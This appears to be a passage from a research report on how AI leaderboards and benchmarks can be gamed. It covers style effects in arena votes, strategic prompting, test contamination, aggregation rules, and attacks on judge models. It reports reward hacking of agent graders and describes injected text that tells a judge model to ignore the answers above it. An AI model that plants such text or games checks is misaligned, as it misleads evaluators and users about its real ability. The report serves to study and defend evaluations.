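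Some long answers win because they are better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step. Style control may therefore lower a model's score for being thorough.

Style control can also add points for brevity. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 between the two rounds. Its gap to Nvidia's assistant grew from 21 points to 93 without style control, but the two stayed level with it. The change could be partly due to chance or different questions, but it suggests that a developer who knows the formula might save money by shortening its model's answers without losing rank.

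### What style control misses

Style control adjusts only for a set list of features, which originally did not include tone. Arena later used a language model to label the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. Part of this advantage may exist because better models also write more positive answers. When Arena also adjusted for tone and emoji, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

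Varied vocabulary is harder to spot. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They measured how many different words an answer used in each stretch of 50 words. After accounting for the models, formatting, length and several other features, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more variety had 16.8% better odds of winning, equivalent to about 27 rating points. The figure was 11.0% (about 18 points) for bold text and 8.3% (about 14 points) for length. Varied vocabulary may just be a sign of a more specific answer, so a developer who added unusual words might gain nothing.

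The choice of adjustment can change a rank more than any of the attacks on votes. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, applying style control to the same votes moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues could not confirm that the ranking adjusted for formatting is a better guide to ability than the unadjusted one. They compared both rankings with seven sets of capability scores that don't depend on arena votes. The adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, from 0.72 to 0.70 in the broadest comparison, but every difference could be due to chance. They recommend publishing both rankings, which would at least show readers which models' ranks depend most on presentation.

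Other arenas have tried different remedies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes adjusting for loading time as well as length and formatting. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, annotators judged answers against detailed criteria and had to justify each choice. The longer answer won 51% of the time, but the answers were short, which left little room for padding. Ordinary visitors to a free website are also unlikely to write a justification for every vote.

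### Choosing prompts that suit a model

Voters can also shift a model's rank through the questions they ask, which Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting. The voter doesn't have to recognise any model. If the target model is unusually good at Hungarian, the voter asks questions in Hungarian and always picks the better answer, which will come from the target more often than usual.

Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of Hungarian battles and 48% of all others. If 10 of 1,000 battles are in Hungarian, A wins about 482 and B is ahead. If voters then add 90 Hungarian battles, A wins about 63 of them and moves barely ahead, with an expected 545.2 wins out of 1,090. Every voter has honestly chosen the answer they preferred, but the overall score now reflects a mix that is 9% Hungarian instead of 1%, so a reader who assumes the usual mix will pick the wrong model.

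Fleisig and colleagues simulated prompt targeting on the same Arena data as their other attacks. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Some models rose by up to 15 places, and ranks began to change with as few as 500 added prompts.

| Model | Language | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Hungarian | 33rd to 18th |
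| Llama 3.1 8B | Croatian | 38th to 23rd |
| Phi-3 Medium | Scots | 46th to 32nd |

At two minutes each, 500 prompts would take one person about 17 hours, and 10,000 would take 333 hours. The voter would also need to read the language well enough to judge the answers, or use a judge model. As with false votes, the number of prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the arena. The text leaderboard of November 2026 would require about 46,000 prompts to match the effect of 500.

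The language results probably overstate what a manipulator could achieve. A language needed only 20 battles to qualify, and with 55 models in the data, a model could look strongest in a language after one or two lucky wins. The simulation then copied those results thousands of times, whereas new prompts would bring new votes and remove some of the luck. The researchers also found that models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles, which is consistent with this.

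A second version of the test is more convincing. Fleisig and colleagues grouped the prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or maths, and still found gains of up to 14 places. These groups are presumably much larger than the set of prompts in Scots, so luck should matter less. Targeting them would also be harder for a site's operators to notice, since a few thousand extra maths questions would look less odd than a sudden wave of prompts in Croatian.

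The largest gain in the study, 45 places, came from combining strategic prompting with strategic nomination, the extra entries described earlier. The researchers first added ten copies of the most helpful model and then added the prompts. Only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places. Together, the copies and prompts would increase the number of battles in the dataset by nearly half, so the 45-place gain is a limit on what the formula allows rather than a gain a developer could expect on a live site.

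Skewed prompts can also bias later tests. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if a site turns its prompts into a fixed test, as Arena did with Arena-Hard, the test may favour the same model and others like it.

### Fixing the mix of prompts

As one remedy, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group a fixed weight. In the example above, the 90 extra battles would then make the Hungarian result more precise, but its weight would remain 1% and B would stay ahead.

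The weights are hard to choose. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting groups evenly, but this could make small groups a better target for vote rigging. If 40 languages had equal weight in a set of 100,000 votes, each would count as much as 2,500 votes. In a language with only 20 battles, one vote would count as much as 125 ordinary votes. Weights based on how people actually use models would avoid this, but someone would have to estimate them and keep them up to date. Arena's mix of prompts has changed a good deal without any known manipulation. The share of Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site launched a Chinese leaderboard, and was down to 6.2% by January 2025.

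Grouping also protects only against the kinds of targeting the site has anticipated. If the site fixes the weight of each language, a manipulator can still ask about whichever subject suits the target model.

Their other proposal avoids fixed groups by smoothing the scores. The smoothed formula uses the two models' strengths, but also gives each answer credit from similar answers to similar prompts, whichever model wrote them. Adding many near-identical battles would raise the credit on both sides, so each new battle should have less effect than the last.

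Fleisig and colleagues propose this method in theory but report no test of it. It would take a lot of computation, because 100,000 battles contain 200,000 answers and about 20 billion pairs of answers to compare. It might also exaggerate some leads. Suppose there are only two models, the similarity between their answers is half the maximum, and one wins 60% of the time. The ordinary formula puts the winner 70 points ahead, while the smoothed formula puts it about 240 points ahead. A site would need to test the method on real votes before relying on it, whereas fixed weights are simple enough to use now.

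### When tuning to an arena is an improvement

Training on what arena users ask is legitimate if the model also gets better for people who have never used the arena. According to Dominguez-Olmedo, Arena's organisers argue that their data helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. A model tuned to Arena may well be the better purchase for a company whose customers resemble Arena's visitors.

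Zilinskas and colleagues compared the unadjusted rankings of 49 models on Compar:IA and LMArena and found a correlation of 0.79, even though Compar:IA's votes were all on conversations in French. This is some evidence that most of what wins votes on one site also wins them on the other. But many models can still change places at that correlation, so it is weak evidence about a gain of two or three ranks at the top.

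Huang, Wang and colleagues found that training on their battles typically made models a little better on tests of conversation and following instructions, and a little worse on tests of knowledge and code. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters while its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points, mostly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. It also became much more willing to help with harmful requests (its score on one test rose from 2.6 to 24.5), which a voter asking an ordinary question would not have noticed.

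Some preferences may also weaken as a conversation continues. On Compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 30% better odds of winning when the user voted after one question, but only 7% better odds when the user had asked at least two. Users choose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that they learn to ignore formatting. To show that a gain is real, a developer could start by checking whether it holds in longer conversations, with new users and on a different site. None of these studies tested a model trained on arena data this way.

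Strategic prompting could never pass it, because the model is the same before and after. But the site can't identify the practice from individual votes, because someone who asks questions in Hungarian to help Reka leaves the same record as someone who asks them because they speak Hungarian.

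## How much of a benchmark suite must be gamed to top it?

A developer who wants a better rank on a benchmark suite has to raise the model's scores, because a suite has no voters to imitate and no visitors who could steer the prompts. The most direct way is to train the model on the test questions. Researchers call test material in training data "contamination", whether or not anyone intended it. The cost of topping a suite this way depends on how much training can raise the score on a single test, how many tests the developer has to cover, and how the organisers combine the scores.

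### Inflating one test

An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how little data a developer needs to game a benchmark suite. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained the first on 15,000 ordinary examples and the second on 1.2 million. They trained the third on 13,735 examples, made up of 10,000 ordinary ones and three copies of every question in six maths and science benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

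| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15,000 ordinary examples | 29.2 | 21.7 | 34.0 | 77.5 | 42.5 |
| 13,735 examples, including the tests | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 77.5 | 53.3 |
| 1.2 million ordinary examples | 62.5 | 60.0 | 37.5 | 92.5 | 61.2 |

The test questions added 10.8 points on average, more than half of what the 1.2 million ordinary examples added, with about 1% as much data. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, one pass over the contaminated set would take very roughly four to eight hours on a modern graphics processor and cost $12 to $25 at $3 an hour.

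The gain was also limited. The model had trained on every question three times and still got nearly half of them wrong, and its AMC score did not change.

Including more copies of a benchmark in the training data can raise scores further. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained very small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. At 316 copies, the lowest achievable prediction error on the test text, estimated from a fitted curve, was 99% lower than with clean training data, so the models could come close to memorising the text. Further training on fresh data reduced the gain. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so a modern model could need quite a different number of copies.

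Training on paraphrased test questions can also raise a model's score. Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for strings of text that also appear in the test, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that paraphrased questions get past such searches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026), fine-tuning on reworded test questions raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments, and by 10 or 11 points when the reworded questions were about as common as in real training data. Accuracy also rose on other questions from the same benchmark, but mostly not on similar benchmarks. Training on questions that only covered similar topics produced no such gain.

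A developer can inflate benchmark scores without meaning to. Spiesberger searched the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open model, and found reworded equivalents of 76% of the questions in a CodeForces programming test and all of those in MBPP, another programming test. Inflating those two scores presumably cost nothing, because nobody set out to do it.

Newer models show more obvious traces. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) cites audits in which an agent, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, which its predecessor never did. The agent kept following those requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. The researchers also showed four public base models, which are not trained as assistants, a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks. Some of the models then wrote other test questions in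 full, with answer options and answers.

The proposed "Anti-Hack score" counts every leaked question as wrong but still includes it in the total. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, including 15 that were leaked, would score 65. This is harsh, since the model might have answered some of the 15 correctly without the leak, but it limits how much a developer can gain from the leaks that auditors find.

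Benchmarks for agents, which give a model a job such as repairing a program and use software to check the result, have a further weakness in their graders. If the checks accept work that doesn't do the job, an agent can score points without the skill, and one flaw may affect many tasks. Training that rewards an agent for passing similar checks may teach it to exploit the flaw, even if the developer never looked for it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *BAITBENCH* measures it by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A flawed grader would keep accepting bad work until somebody repaired it, even if new questions removed the benefit of memorised answers.

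### Tasks as voters

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, asked on how many tests a developer would have to inflate a model's scores to top a whole suite. They treat the suite as an election in which the models are candidates, each task is a voter that ranks them by their scores, and the leaderboard is the result. Training a model on a task's test data amounts to bribing that voter, which moves the model up in that voter's ranking without changing the order of the other models.

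Election theorists call this shift bribery. In the version used here, the voters are tasks, and each has a fixed price no matter how far the target model moves up its ranking. A developer who pays for a task might as well move the target to first place on it.

The comparison lets the researchers use existing results about elections. One concerns the Borda count, described earlier, and another rule called mean win rate. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. If no two models tie on any task, mean win rate and the Borda count produce the same ranking.

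Finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under both rules. No known algorithm can solve every case quickly as the suite grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

NP-hardness offers very little protection in practice. It describes the worst case, and a real suite may be easy to solve. It also applies to finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to game, while a developer may accept any set that takes little effort. When every task takes the same effort, a known fast method for the Borda count never needs more than 1.5 times the minimum number of tasks, plus one, so if 10 tasks would be enough, it finds a set of at most 16. Standard software can find the exact minimum for suites of the usual size. Gordienko and colleagues ran their entire analysis, which covered more than 4,500 models, in about two hours on a laptop. A developer who trains on every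 task doesn't need to find a smaller set at all.

### Counting datasets under four rules

The more useful measure is what the paper calls instance-level robustness. This is the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to put a given model first, or tied for first, for a given set of scores, rivals and rule for combining the scores. The number depends on the rule as follows.

- **Mean.** The leader has the highest average score. The developer sorts the tasks by how much training would add to each, and takes the largest gains first until their total covers the gap. If G₁ is the largest gain, G₂ the next largest and so on, the answer is the smallest k for which G₁ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ, where m is the number of tasks and Δ is the target's deficit in average score.
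- **Median.** The leader has the highest middle score. The developer finds the best median among the rivals and counts how many more tasks must reach it before the target's own median does.
- **Pairwise majority.** The leader must match or beat every other model on at least half of the tasks. The developer needs a set of tasks that achieves this against all rivals at once.
- **Mean win rate.** The developer needs a set of tasks that closes the target's deficit in average win rate against every rival at once. Each task counts twice, because the target gains places on it and any rival it overtakes loses one.

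Suppose a suite has five tasks. A rival model scores 0.80 on each, and the target model scores 0.78 on four and 0.40 on the fifth. Training the target on a task raises its score on that task to 1.

The rival's scores add up to 4.00 and the target's to 3.52. Training on just one dataset, the weak task, raises the target's total by 0.60 to 4.12, which puts it first when models are ranked by mean score.

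Under the median, the target needs three scores of at least 0.80, so the developer must train on three tasks. Pairwise majority also requires training on three, since the target must win three of the five tasks. The same is true of mean win rate, because with only two models, the one that wins more tasks ranks first.

Mean win rate differs from pairwise majority only when there is more than one rival. If we add nine models that score 0.79 on every task, the rival beats all ten other models on each task and the target beats none. If the developer trains on four tasks, the target gets 40 wins, but the rival still gets 46, because it beats nine models on each of those four tasks and ten on the fifth. The target comes out ahead, by 50 to 45, only if the developer trains on all five. The other three rules give the same answers as before.

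### The results for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

Gordienko and colleagues applied these rules to two real suites. The first was MMLU, with its 57 subjects treated as separate datasets. The scores for 22 models came from the MMLU leaderboard on HELM, Stanford University's framework for testing language models. Mai and Liang introduced this leaderboard in May 2024, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, because developers were measuring MMLU inconsistently. The second suite was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with scores for 4,507 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

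For each model, the researchers assumed that training would lift it to a perfect score and counted the datasets it needed to come first. The table gives the median count for all models and for the quarter with the highest average scores, and the share of all models that needed five datasets or fewer.

| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | MMLU, five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, five or fewer |
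|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 6.5 | 14% | 13 (54%) | 9 | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9.5 | 9% | 12 (50%) | 10 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 18 | 5% | 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 21 | 5% | 22 (92%) | 18 | 0.49% |

Mean win rate was the hardest rule for a typical model to game in both suites. The mean was by far the easiest to game on MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard it was slightly harder to game than the median and pairwise majority.

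Strong models are the greater worry, however, because most of the 4,507 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were small and few of their developers could have hoped for first place. For models with more than 40 billion parameters, the median number of BIG-Bench Hard tasks a developer would need to game fell to 8 under the mean and median rules, 10 under pairwise majority and 14 under mean win rate. The gap between the best and worst rules was still wide, but these counts are far lower than the headline figures.

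The share of models that could win with five datasets includes any model that is already first and needs none. On MMLU, this share is 5% of 22 models under mean win rate and pairwise majority. That is one model, which must be the leader, so no challenger could take first place with five subjects under either rule, while two could under the mean.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares correspond to about 44 models under the mean, 47 under the median, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Slightly fewer of the closest contenders reached the top under pairwise majority than under mean win rate, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Mean win rate's advantage is clearest for models that start further back.

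### If training doesn't give a perfect score

Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect scores favours the developer. The assumption also affects how the rules compare, because the mean depends on how much a model's score rises, whereas the other rules depend mostly on which models it overtakes.

For the five-task example, the table compares perfect scores with a gain of 11 points per task, close to the average gain in the Qwen experiment.

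| Rule | One rival, perfect scores | One rival, 11-point gain | Ten rivals, perfect scores | Ten rivals, 11-point gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pairwise majority | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean win rate | 3 | 3 | 5 | impossible |

With smaller gains of 11 points per task, the mean goes from the easiest rule to game to one of the hardest. Training on four tasks would add 0.44 in total, just short of the 0.48 the target needs, so the developer has to train on all five. The median and pairwise majority still require three tasks, because 11 points is more than enough to lift 0.78 past 0.80. Under mean win rate with ten rivals, the target can't win, because its score on its weak task rises only to 0.51, which is still last.

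This is only one example, and its numbers make the contrast sharp. A real suite with several very weak scores and a small gap at the top might behave differently. But the example suggests that the finding against the mean depends heavily on assuming a developer can turn a terrible score into a perfect one. The finding in favour of mean win rate looks safer, because smaller gains can only make that rule harder to game.

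Three copies of each question were far too few to produce a perfect score in the Qwen experiment, but the experiments with MATH suggest that hundreds might be enough. A developer who wanted to avoid attention would probably not want a perfect score anyway, because a model that jumped from 0.40 to 1.00 on one task and was ordinary on the rest would look suspicious.

The paper also assumes that training on one dataset leaves scores on the others unchanged. Training on leaked data can make a model worse on other datasets, so a developer would have to game more of them to reach the top. It could also help, since Spiesberger found that gains spread to other questions from the same benchmark. MMLU's subjects share a format and sometimes overlap, as with high-school and college physics. If training on one subject raises scores on others, a developer would need fewer subjects than the table shows.

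### What an extra dataset costs

Instance-level robustness counts every dataset equally, although MMLU's subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions. Gordienko and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting questions instead of datasets. On MMLU, the median share of questions that a developer had to game was 16% under the mean, 19% under the median, 26% under pairwise majority and 60% under mean win rate. Pairwise majority looks weaker by this measure than before because the developer can pick the subjects with few questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the tasks are similar in size, the results hardly changed.

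Neither measure is a good guide to the dollar cost. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so 100 copies of the full set would come to about 281 million tokens, assuming 200 tokens per question. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that much text would cost very roughly $25 to $50, and training one 100 times larger might cost $5,000. The difference in cost between gaming 16 subjects and gaming 45 is therefore trivial for any developer that can train a competitive model.

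Training on more of a suite's datasets raises the risk of getting caught. Suppose an auditor has a 5% chance of noticing the contamination of any one dataset, independently of the others. A developer who trains on 16 datasets would have a 56% chance of being caught, and one who trains on 45 would have a 90% chance. The 5% is only an illustration, and it could be much lower if the developer rewords the questions. Real chances wouldn't be independent either, since a method that hides one dataset probably hides the rest. Still, the number of datasets is a better measure of how much a developer has to hide than of how much it has to spend.

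### Why HELM went back to the mean

HELM used mean win rate at first and later gave it up, which makes it a useful test of the paper's advice. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM's developers chose mean win rate because averaging scores from tasks with different scales makes little sense. In 2025, a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score. Its developers said that mean win rate depends on which models are being compared and reacts strongly to small differences in scores.

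Both objections apply to the five-task example. Adding the nine extra models raised the number of datasets the target needed from three to five, although neither the target nor its rival had changed. Mean win rate shares the Borda count's weakness to strategic nomination, so a developer could exploit this dependence by entering models that hurt a rival. The second objection applies because the target trailed the nine extra models by a single point on four of the five tasks, and mean win rate penalised that as much as a gap of 39 points. On a subject with 100 questions, one more right answer could raise a model nine places.

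The importance of the first objection depends on who controls the list of models. Stanford's researchers chose which models to test, so a developer couldn't easily add extra entries to help its own model. Nomination would be a much more serious threat on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had 4,507 models, many of them close variants from the same uploader. The second objection applies to every leaderboard, and is probably strongest at the top of an old benchmark, where the leading models have nearly the same scores.

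Pairwise majority is a reasonable compromise. The result between two models doesn't depend on any third model, so extra entries can't change it. For the top quarter of models on MMLU, it was nearly as hard to game as mean win rate, requiring a median of 18 gamed subjects compared with 21. It still ignores the size of each difference, and it can fail to produce a winner, because A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. In both suites, though, one model beat every other.

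HELM is unlikely to settle the matter. Its later leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), stayed with mean scores, and the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page. An organiser choosing a rule could publish the ranking under both the mean and pairwise majority. A model that came first under only one would deserve a closer look.

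### Tuning every model before the test

Changing the rule makes gaming harder but leaves developers with the same reasons to try. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) looks for a way to remove those reasons. It focuses on training on questions similar to the test's and in the same format, a milder practice than training on the test questions themselves. Most benchmarks don't prohibit this, and it is difficult to detect.

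They describe the contest as a game. The benchmark's designer moves first by choosing how to test the models. Each developer then decides how much extra training to do for that benchmark. A developer's payoff is

payoff = reward for its rank − cost of the extra training

and its score depends on the model's underlying capability and the total amount of benchmark-specific training. The question is whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

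The researchers first prove that any equilibrium must rank the models by capability. The developer of the last-place model then gets the same reward however much extra training it does, so it does none. The developer just above doesn't need extra training either, because its better model will stay ahead without it, and the same reasoning applies to every developer up the table. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody does extra training.

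But that state lasts only if nobody can profit by breaking it. If moving up one place is worth $1,000 and overtaking the next model costs $100, the lower-ranked developer will pay. The developer it overtakes then has a reason to respond, and the contest never settles. The researchers conclude that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but their theorem proves this only when at least one place on the table is worth more than it costs to take. It also assumes that each developer picks a definite amount of training rather than choosing at random between several.

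The condition seems easy to meet. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. According to these curves, one model needed only 18 training steps, or 144 examples at eight per step, to overtake the next. Training on that many examples would cost almost nothing.

Their remedy is tune-before-test, which Zhang, Hardt and another colleague had proposed in 2025 to make rankings more consistent. The benchmark designer fine-tunes every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Extra training brings smaller and smaller gains, so a developer then needs far more of it to overtake another model. When the designer gave every model 3,000 steps, the smallest number of additional steps that would change the ranking rose from 18 to 384,668, or about 3.1 million examples.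 Once overtaking takes more training than it is worth at every rank, developers have no reason to try, and the models stay in order of capability.

The figure of 384,668 comes from extending the fitted curves, since nobody trained a model for that long, and is better read as "a great deal more" than as an exact figure. The paper also estimates that about four steps of tuning would be enough if a higher place were worth 1,000 steps of training. The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so this estimate could be far off.

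The result depends on several assumptions about how models learn:

- A more capable model scores higher than a less capable one after any equal amount of training.
- Each further step of training helps less than the one before, and the score eventually levels off.
- The extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one never shrinks as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues checked these assumptions on nine benchmarks, using model size within the Qwen2.5 family as a stand-in for capability. A single family is the easiest case, because its developer trained the models in similar ways. Models from different companies may learn at different rates, so one that starts behind may overtake another. The theory also assumes that a single number describes a model's capability on a given benchmark, and that developers know one another's capabilities.

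Tune-before-test also requires the designer to pay for tuning every model and to have access to do it, which the developer of a closed model may refuse. Tuning also changes what the test measures. A buyer who will use a model without tuning it may not care how well it performs after 3,000 steps of tuning. And tune-before-test does little about leaked test questions, because tuning on similar questions gives uncontaminated models some of what a specialist has, but not the answers that a contaminated model has memorised.

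### Private and changing tests

A developer needs to know which datasets will count before choosing which ones to train on. In the five-task example, training on the single weak task put the target model first by mean score. If the organisers instead drew five tasks in secret from a pool of 50, that weak task would have only a one in ten chance of being included.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this idea with a broader aim. They want developers to improve everything that matters to society, including skills the organisers haven't thought of testing. If the organisers publish a fixed list of tasks, a developer has no reason to improve anything else, and the researchers prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome if it leaves out anything that matters.

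Suppose the organisers draw a single task at random after the developer has submitted its model. The developer does best by training for every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely each one seems. If its guesses match what society needs, the result is the best possible. Keeping the tasks secret helps the organisers, because a well-informed developer may also prepare for tasks that the organisers don't have.

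One random task gives a very noisy score, though. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a score from one task has a standard error of 20 points, and a score from 16 tasks has one of about 5. More tasks make the ranking more reliable but also show the developer more of what the organisers test. For a developer that starts with an accurate picture of what society needs, Truong and colleagues prove that

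loss after t rounds ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + F)

where the loss is how far the model falls short of the best possible one, k is the number of tasks drawn in each round, F is the number of tasks that matter, and B is the largest difference any single task can show between two models. The loss can never exceed B in any case. The guarantee therefore says nothing once the organisers have revealed a third as many tasks as there are in F. With 400 tasks and 10 drawn each week, that takes 14 weeks. A private test may well stay useful for longer, but this theorem no longer promises it.

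The organisers have to find out which kinds of task the suite is missing, for instance from users' reports of failures, and add them. New questions of the existing kinds don't solve the problem, because the developer is learning which kinds of task come up rather than specific questions.

Truong and colleagues simulated this with results from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used the answers of 48 AI systems to sort 13,542 questions by eight underlying skills, and assumed that the organisers knew of only four. Over 200 rounds, the loss grew steadily if the organisers never corrected their mix of tasks, and faster if they drew more tasks each round. If they corrected the mix, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting the mix slowly, which the researchers point out is how many benchmarks work by default.

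The simulation assumes that the theory's conditions hold, so it doesn't show how much a real company would change its training. The theory depends on what developers believe about a hidden test, and a developer that correctly guessed the organisers cared about only four skills would train for those four. Secrecy is also hard to keep. When organisers test a closed model on its developer's own servers, the developer receives the questions, just as it receives an arena's prompts.

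Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the results, so readers must trust the organisers more. Keeping a test fresh takes steady work. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

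## How cheaply can a judge model be fooled?

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a story or explaining a bug, have no answer key, so many benchmarks use a judge model to mark the answers. A developer who knows what the judge rewards can raise a model's rank even if the model has never seen the test prompts.

### From prompt to win rate

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes a typical example, Arena-Hard v2.0, in detail. Its main set has 500 prompts on coding and maths. For each one, the judge receives the question, the contestant's answer and a reference answer from a fixed baseline model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The judge is instructed to write its own answer first, compare the other two, and return one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The benchmark then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, because judge models often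 favour an answer for its position.

A tie gives each side half a win, a slight preference gives the preferred answer one win, and a strong preference gives it three. Suppose a contestant's 1,000 verdicts are 200 strong wins, 300 slight wins, 100 ties, 250 slight losses and 150 strong losses. It has 950 wins to the baseline's 750, so its win rate is 56%. Two older benchmarks are simpler. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge picks the better of two answers to each of 805 prompts. In MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rival answer.

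On an arena, a manipulator can test a trick only on the live site, where every vote leaves a record. With a judge-model benchmark, the judge and its instructions are often public and anyone can pay to query the same model, so a developer can try thousands of answers in private and submit only what works. At $5 per million tokens, the price assumed earlier for vote rigging, a verdict that uses 2,000 tokens costs one cent and a full run of 1,000 verdicts costs $10. All query costs below use this assumed price.

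A model's rank can change without any manipulation. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini three times with the same settings. The overall score moved by only about a point, but 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Ranked against 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th. A developer that reported its own results could have gained four places by paying about $20 for two extra runs and reporting the best one. Human votes have a similar weakness, since Huang, Shen and colleagues found that neither human-voted nor model-judged rankings were systematically more sensitive to deleted votes.

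### A constant answer that beat real models

The best-known attack on these benchmarks uses planted text, wording in an answer that addresses or confuses the judge instead of answering the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that return the same text for every prompt, and tested them on three benchmarks with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

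Answers containing a request to be picked, or a claim to meet every criterion, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Answers that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions did much better. The successful text included an instruction to ignore the answers above it, followed by a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. GPT-4 tended to pick the first of two answers when it couldn't tell them apart, and the researchers arranged the labels so that the null model won in either order.

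They improved this text by random search, changing a few words at a time and keeping changes that made a win more likely. For AlpacaEval, they used 10 prompts from a public dataset and 384 steps, without looking at the benchmark's own prompts. That would take 3,840 queries, or twice as many if each step tested both answer orders, and cost roughly $40 to $80.

| Benchmark | Text written by hand | After random search | Best real model before October 2024 |
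|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% verified, 78.5% unverified |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's length adjustment is meant to stop padded answers from winning. It raised the null model's win rate by almost 10 points, from an unadjusted 76.9%, because the model's answers were short.

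Two defences failed. The first was to keep the judge's instructions secret and publish only paraphrases. Zheng and colleagues ran their search on paraphrased instructions, then tested the result on the official ones. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the null model still had a win rate of 80.2%, or 92.1% after the length adjustment. The second was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filter accepted the handwritten text when its threshold was loose enough to accept every answer from the reference model.

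An organiser who looked at the answers would have noticed the same text 805 times. But the researchers also attached their text to real answers from GPT-3.5, which got the win rate above 90% with Llama 3 judges. A check for identical answers would miss these, but a person who read one would notice the added text.

Much shorter planted text can fool a judge that gives scores. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, built four-word phrases one word at a time, each time choosing the word that most raised a small open model's scores. Adding one such phrase to chat replies raised their average score from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5. Phrases designed for pairwise comparisons had less effect, raising the chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Some of the scoring phrases also worked on GPT-3.5, though less reliably for summaries than for chat.

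Pairwise comparison is therefore a useful protection, but comparing every pair of 16 answers in both orders takes 240 queries, while scoring them takes 16. Comparing each answer with a single baseline, as Arena-Hard does, avoids most of the extra queries. The null models still beat two pairwise benchmarks, so pairwise comparison isn't enough by itself.

### Planted text and newer judges

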